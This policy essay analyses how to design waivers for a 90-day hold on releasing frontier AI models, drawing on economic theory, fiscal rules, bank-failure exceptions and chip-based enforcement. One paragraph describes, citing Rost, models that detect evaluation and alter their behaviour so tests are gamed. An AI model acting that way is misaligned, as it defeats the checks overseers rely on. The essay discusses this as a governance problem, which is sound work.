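*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models an agent who knows more than the principal but is biased towards higher actions. The principal decides which actions to allow and can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action below the threshold without verification. To go above it, the agent must request verification, and then takes the efficient action given the facts.

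For an AI hold, the legislature would be the principal, the official would be the agent, and the action would be the number of days cut from the 90. The official might be free to cut up to 15 days, but would need an outside evaluator's test to cut more.

If verification is more expensive, the principal may do better to require it only for intermediate actions. The official could then cut 15 days or 70 days without a check, but not 40. Presumably this works because an official who wants to cut 40 days would find 70 excessive. It would do little to stop an official whom a developer has persuaded to end the hold altogether. Halac and Yared also show that the simple threshold with an escape clause is always best if the principal can't commit to an outcome that looks inefficient after deciding whether to verify and seeing any result. Legislatures often can't make that commitment, for the same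 reason that a well-meaning regulator waives a hold.

Suppose a check always reveals whether a model is harmless but lowers social welfare by 3. If only developers with harmless models apply, checks lower welfare by an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per trigger, and the override gains 6.8 of the possible 8. If every developer applies because applying is free, the gain falls to 8 − 3 = 5.

Existing grounds for an override vary a lot in how easy they are to check. The economic indicators in the World Trade Organization's escape clause are much easier to verify than the "disproportionate economic hardship" of small refineries.

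Checking may also fail if a model detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that disclosure works when a company is keeping a trade secret, but not when a model behaves this way. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it is right, publishing a test result won't help when the model has gamed the test.

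### Why "a rival is doing it" is hard to check

A developer that wants a waiver because of a rival is claiming that the rival has a comparable model or soon will, that the rival's safeguards are worse, and that the hold would therefore prevent little harm. Most of the evidence for the first two claims is inside the rival company, which does not want to share it. The third is a prediction about what would happen with and without the hold.

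The claim can also be true for almost any applicant. With four close rivals, as in the Anthropic example, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one can't make a strong safety case. Applicants could then use this ground to seek a waiver for most triggers, whether or not their own models were dangerous. Two developers could even each cite the waiver that the other was about to get.

Governments have the same difficulty with foreign rivals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that modified chips could certify facts such as "this model was trained with less than X computing power" without revealing the exact figure. That would help establish how large a rival's model was, but it would reveal much less about the rival's safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe designing tests that a developer can't cheat as a very difficult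 open problem.

An evaluator with staff inside both companies could confirm a narrow claim, for example that the rival has already released a model with the same ability. A waiver based on what a rival might do next is much harder to justify.

### Who proposes and who must agree

Many American states limit how much their governments can tax or spend. Officials can usually exceed the limit if a supermajority of the legislature agrees or voters approve in a referendum.

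*Optimal Fiscal Limits* (Coate, 2014) shows that requiring voters to approve an override may give them little protection. Suppose a town caps spending at 10 percent of local income, and after a bad winter the voters would prefer 12 percent. A politician who wants to spend far more can propose 14. The voters must accept this or stay at 10, and both are 2 points away from what they want, so the politician can get 14. In general, if voters want σ and the limit is l, the most they will accept is 2σ − l. When the politician is this biased, the override leaves voters no better off than staying at the limit. They gain from it when the politician's bias is small or absent.

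*Optimal fiscal limits with overrides* (Coate and Milton, 2019) finds that citizens can do better if the rule also limits what the politician may propose. If overrides were capped at 12.5 percent, the voters in the example would end up half a point from what they want instead of 2 points.

A minister could exploit the hospital emergency in the same way, by asking a board to approve the model's release to everyone. The board might agree because refusing would leave the hospitals without it. If the rule allowed a release only to the hospitals, or let the board amend the proposal, the minister could not use the emergency to get a wider release.

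It isn't clear that a supermajority helps. Azzimonti, Battaglini and Coate calibrated a model of a balanced-budget rule to the US economy and found that a rule with a supermajority override had no effect on policy or citizens' welfare. However, Grüner (2017) argues in *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* that a two-stage vote in which deficits need a supermajority can come close to the best decision available.

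Requiring several bodies to approve a waiver helps if they make mistakes independently. Suppose one official would approve waivers for 30 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones. Ignoring lobbying costs, this override is worth 7.2 less than the automatic rule. If three such officials must all agree, and they judge independently, they approve waivers for only 2.7 percent of dangerous models (0.3³) but still 73 percent of harmless ones (0.9³). The override is then worth about 4.5 more than the rule. But if all three rely on the same briefing, requiring three approvals is no better than requiring one.

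### The American exception for failing banks

The 1991 law that requires American supervisors to act against weak banks also created an override that several bodies must approve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors lose money above the insured $250,000. The override lets it depart from this rule if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

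The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Treasury secretary decides in consultation with the president, but only after two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board have recommended the override in writing. The secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews each case. The FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on banks.

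Officials have used the exception six times, five of them in 2008 and 2009. Congress had intended it for resolving failed banks, but in those years officials also used it to justify two programmes open to healthy banks. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) raised concerns about moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect others to bear the losses. The same year, Congress restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has taken over.

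The sixth use was in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. They were the 16th and 29th largest American banks, and few people had thought either too big to fail. The process took about two days, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), and let the FDIC protect every deposit at both banks. The FDIC puts the cost at $16.7 billion.

Withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed the next week and then stabilised. GAO thinks the intervention probably helped, but says it is unclear what would have happened without it. The Congressional Research Service notes that policymakers with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", and that other banks might have coped alone.

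Requiring several approvals did not prevent a fast response, and speed would matter in an emergency like the hospital one. It is less clear that the requirement would stop a mistaken override, because both boards faced the same alarming evidence over the same weekend. The Federal Reserve had also been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, and the FDIC had been Signature's, so both had some reason to limit the damage. A recent law requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision when officials use the exception.

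### An all-or-nothing vote

In the decade before 1988, the Pentagon closed almost no major military bases, largely because members of Congress protected the ones in their own districts. In 1990 Congress adopted a procedure that made it harder for members to protect bases. The Pentagon proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission held public hearings and could change the list. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole. If he accepted it, it took effect unless Congress voted down the whole list. Four lists went through this procedure between 1991 and 2005, and Congress let all of them take effect.

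The procedure did not remove politics entirely. In 1995 Bill Clinton accepted the list but planned to keep jobs at two large air force depots, in California and Texas, by handing their work to private contractors. Many in Congress saw this as an attempt to win votes in two big states, and Congress did not authorise another round until 2001.

A legislature could similarly limit itself to lifting all of a regulator's current holds or none, so that no member could rescue one favoured company. This would work as long as each developer wanted an exemption only for itself, but it would be a bad idea if every leading developer were on hold at once, because they would all lobby for the same vote. In the earlier example with five unprepared developers, a waiver for all of them was worth granting, although a waiver for one was not.

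### Making an override expensive

New Zealand relied on publicity to create the fixed cost that Lohmann attaches to an override. Under its central bank law of 1989, the government could direct the bank to pursue a goal other than stable prices for up to 12 months, but only by a formal order that it had to publish and present to parliament. No government appears to have used the power. Governments did agree looser inflation targets with the bank's governor, changing the range from 0–2 percent to 0–3 percent in 1996 and to 1–3 percent in 2002. Those changes were also public, but agreeing a new target looks less like breaking a promise than ordering the bank to abandon the old one does.

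A government that raises tariffs under the World Trade Organization's escape clause is supposed to compensate its trading partners, and they can retaliate if it doesn't. In 2002 George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The European Union threatened tariffs on other American exports, including citrus fruit, and the organisation's judges ruled against the United States. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, more than a year early.

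This system has gaps. If a safeguard follows the rules and imports have risen in absolute terms, trading partners must wait three years before retaliating, so a short override may carry no penalty. Buzard's model of trade lobbying suggests that the penalty may also fall on the wrong people. Retaliation over the steel tariffs would have hurt citrus growers, although steelmakers were the ones who had benefited. The bank exception has a similar flaw. The FDIC had to consider who benefited from the 2023 rescue, but it charged 110 banks, and the rescued depositors paid nothing as depositors.

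An AI developer could instead pay a deposit, which it would lose if the model proved dangerous. In the earlier lobbying example, a developer without an opponent could buy the release of a dangerous model if it gained more than 80. If it also expected to lose 20, it would need to gain more than 100, the most any developer could gain, so r would fall from 0.2 to zero. Developers with harmless models would get their money back, so g would not fall. If only half of wrongful overrides were discovered, the deposit would have to be 40.

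The official's agency should not keep the forfeited money. If the official valued it as much as a contribution, the money would make up for the smaller contribution that the developer could afford, and r would return to 0.2.

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that only penalties can restrain and finds that the best incentives are "bang-bang", or all-or-nothing. This finding gives some support for forfeiting either the whole deposit or none of it, which would also leave developers less to negotiate about.

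### Names and recorded challenges

Publishing overrides restrains officials more if people know who made each decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that every consequential decision about frontier AI should have a named owner and a written record made before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. If the decision-maker overrode a warning, the public summary would name them. The challengers' names would stay with an outside supervisor to protect junior staff.

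They insist that someone challenge the decision before it is made, and that this person's pay and promotion not depend on its going ahead. An objection logged afterwards may show that someone disagreed, but it comes too late to change the decision.

Holding officials personally responsible for overrides could also lead them to refuse justified ones. People are more likely to blame an official for a disaster than for a 90-day delay, so an official may refuse every application to avoid blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge how a decision was made instead of how it turned out, and supervisors to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. Their example is the Swiss regulator, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before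 the bank collapsed in 2023.

They also say that rules "relocate" discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger, which fits what European governments did under the deficit limit. A finding that the trigger was not met should therefore also include reasons and the name of whoever made it. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. The researchers acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't establish that it would work.

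### Expiry and the way back

When Congress narrowed the bank exception in 2010, it temporarily authorized a guarantee of certain large business deposits, then let that authority expire. Expiry worked less well for the temporary fixes to Medicare fees, because each deadline gave doctors another occasion to lobby.

Suppose a waiver lasts 30 days, harm builds up evenly over the full 90 days, and the evaluator catches every wrongful waiver when it expires. Each wrongful override then loses about 27 instead of 80, so the term 48r shrinks to 16r. If the official also catches every false alarm, the highest tolerable r rises from 17 to 50 percent. But a developer with a harmless model may have to apply three times, which raises L.

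A temporary waiver should cover only use through the developer's own servers, where the developer can switch the model off when the waiver expires. Expiry is useless if the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them before then.

The IMF advises governments to explain how they will return to a fiscal rule, and that advice also applies here. When the waiver ended, the developer would withdraw the model and complete the remaining days of the hold, unless the evaluator had cleared the model. Customers would need to know the withdrawal date from the start so that they did not come to rely on the model.

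### Who gets a hearing

In many of its proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who lobbies its decision-makers in person to file a public summary, usually within two business days, so opponents can read it and reply. AI waivers could have a similar log. Such a log would have made the undocumented meetings in the steel exclusion process harder to hide. But one kept by the agency that licenses chip exports would not have covered the approaches Nvidia's chief executive made directly to the president.

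Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest declarations of interest, a cooling-off period before a supervisor's staff can work for a developer, and paying assessors from a pooled fund so that no developer pays its own. Many of the people able to judge a frontier model have worked for a leading developer or will later, so strict bars on conflicts of interest that excluded all of them could leave the official with poor advice and reduce g.

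It is harder to hear all sides equally when a decision is urgent. In 2023 the bank regulators gathered information from market participants and companies, and Treasury also considered the views of asset managers. The banks that end up paying get no formal hearing under the procedure.

One remedy is to appoint someone in advance to argue against waivers. For about four centuries the Catholic Church paid an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against proposed saints. After the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, the pope named saints much faster. Other changes to the procedure probably contributed, so the example is only suggestive. For an AI waiver, this person would need access to the model and to every test the developer had run, including failed ones, to prevent selective reporting.

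### Overrides that can only tighten

A rule could let an official impose or lengthen a hold but never shorten one, as with the waiting period in Amodei's proposal. Developers would then have no waiver to ask for, so r would be zero. But g would be zero as well, and nobody could lift the hold for the hospitals.

It would also give campaigners a power that their opponents lacked. California's environmental review law similarly lets opponents sue to delay a project that a local government has approved, but nobody can use it to speed a project up. Business rivals and trade unions have brought such suits, as well as environmental groups. An AI developer's rivals could likewise support a safety campaign to delay a competitor.

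Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. If an official could hold a model for 14 days when the forecast was below 30 percent, the loss from delaying a harmless model would be about 3 instead of 20. The term 18h in the earlier inequality for this power, 18h + L < 8k, would fall to 2.8h if the independent body ended each mistaken stop on time. The rule would have to forbid a second stop without new evidence, because seven stops in a row would last 98 days.

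### Commitments that nobody can revoke

Petrie and colleagues propose building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could monitor the data and instructions going in and out, and block any use that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. A developer could use such chips to encrypt a new model so that it would run for customers only after 90 days.

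Whoever can change the rules on the chip can grant an override. Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner can change the rules, the developer can still break its promise. If nobody can, lobbyists have no official to ask for a waiver, but nobody can correct a mistake either. In the earlier example, the lost power to respond to emergencies was worth 17 per trigger.

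If nobody has the authority to override a commitment, people may still reverse it through an improvised and divisive procedure, as happened with an investment fund called the DAO. In 2016 its investors put money under the control of software on the Ethereum network that nobody had authority to overrule. An attacker found a flaw and diverted roughly $50 million. Most of the network's users then adopted a new version of Ethereum's history that returned the money, but a minority kept the old one.

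Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be updateable so that outdated ones don't accumulate. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The body that issued updates would be an obvious target for lobbying, since it could loosen every hold at once. It could also make the chips stop working by not issuing an update.

The technology is not yet fully developed, and early versions may be less secure. Even a perfect version couldn't be used to check whether the panel's forecast was honest. Someone would still have to signal to the chips that the forecast had passed 30 percent, and developers would have a strong incentive to pressure that person.

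### An override for the 90-day hold

A workable override for the running example might allow only two grounds, and a rival's conduct would not be one of them. The first is that an outside evaluator, using a test chosen before the panel reported, finds that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second is an emergency outside the developer's control in which the hold does serious harm. A public body with no role in promoting AI, such as a health or cybersecurity agency, would have to certify the emergency.

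A named official would propose the waiver, and four of five board members would have to approve it. The board could narrow the proposal but not widen it. Before the waiver took effect, the official would publish the reasons for it and the strongest objection, withholding only secret evidence. The waiver would last 14 days and cover use only through the developer's servers. In an emergency, it would cover only the users who needed the model.

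| Feature | Main effect on 48r + L < 8g | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test, chosen in advance | Lowers r | Lowers g, because some harmless models fail |
| No waiver because of a rival | Lowers r and L | Keeps some holds that avert little harm |
| Named official and four of five votes | Lowers r | Lowers g if members fear blame |
| 14-day limit and restricted use | Lowers the 48, because each wrongful override does less harm | Raises L through renewals, and spares harmless models only part of the delay |
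| Refundable deposit | Lowers r, and lowers L by deterring weak applications | Hard on small developers |
| Logged contacts and an appointed opponent | Lowers r | Raises L somewhat |
| No second application without new evidence | Lowers L | Lowers g slightly |

The test makes the largest difference. In the worst case from the lobbying example, where the official couldn't recognise false alarms, the override was worth 24 less than the automatic rule. If the official could lift the hold only after the model passed the follow-up test described earlier, r would be 5 percent and g 50 percent. The override would then be worth 1.6 more than the rule, as long as the result arrived at the start of the hold. A deposit that costs developers of dangerous models 20 on average would discourage those who stand to gain less than that. It would cut r to 4 percent and raise the override's advantage to about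 2.1. If lobbying wasted more than that per trigger, the automatic rule would still be better.

The emergency ground could be worth much more. If releasing a model only to hospitals removes nine-tenths of the danger and still gives them the full benefit, each genuine emergency override gains 394, compared with 340 for a general release. With one emergency in every 20 triggers, the gain averages nearly 20 per trigger. Developers would try to pass off ordinary holds as emergencies, but releasing a dangerous model only to hospitals would lose about 8, compared with 80 for a general release. Even if half of the developers with dangerous models succeeded, the loss would average only about 2.4 per trigger. With one emergency in every 200 triggers, however, the gain would average about 2 per trigger, less than the loss from the same amount of abuse.

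For models below 30 percent, the official could impose a single 14-day stop, which only the board could extend. If chips enforced any part of the hold, the board would need a key to release it.

Developers facing this procedure would probably try to influence the evaluator, since the size of r and the chance of a waiver both depend heavily on the test. The official who proposes waivers should therefore not choose the evaluator, and a pooled fund should pay for the evaluation. The developer should not learn which test the evaluator will use until it is too late to train the model to pass it.
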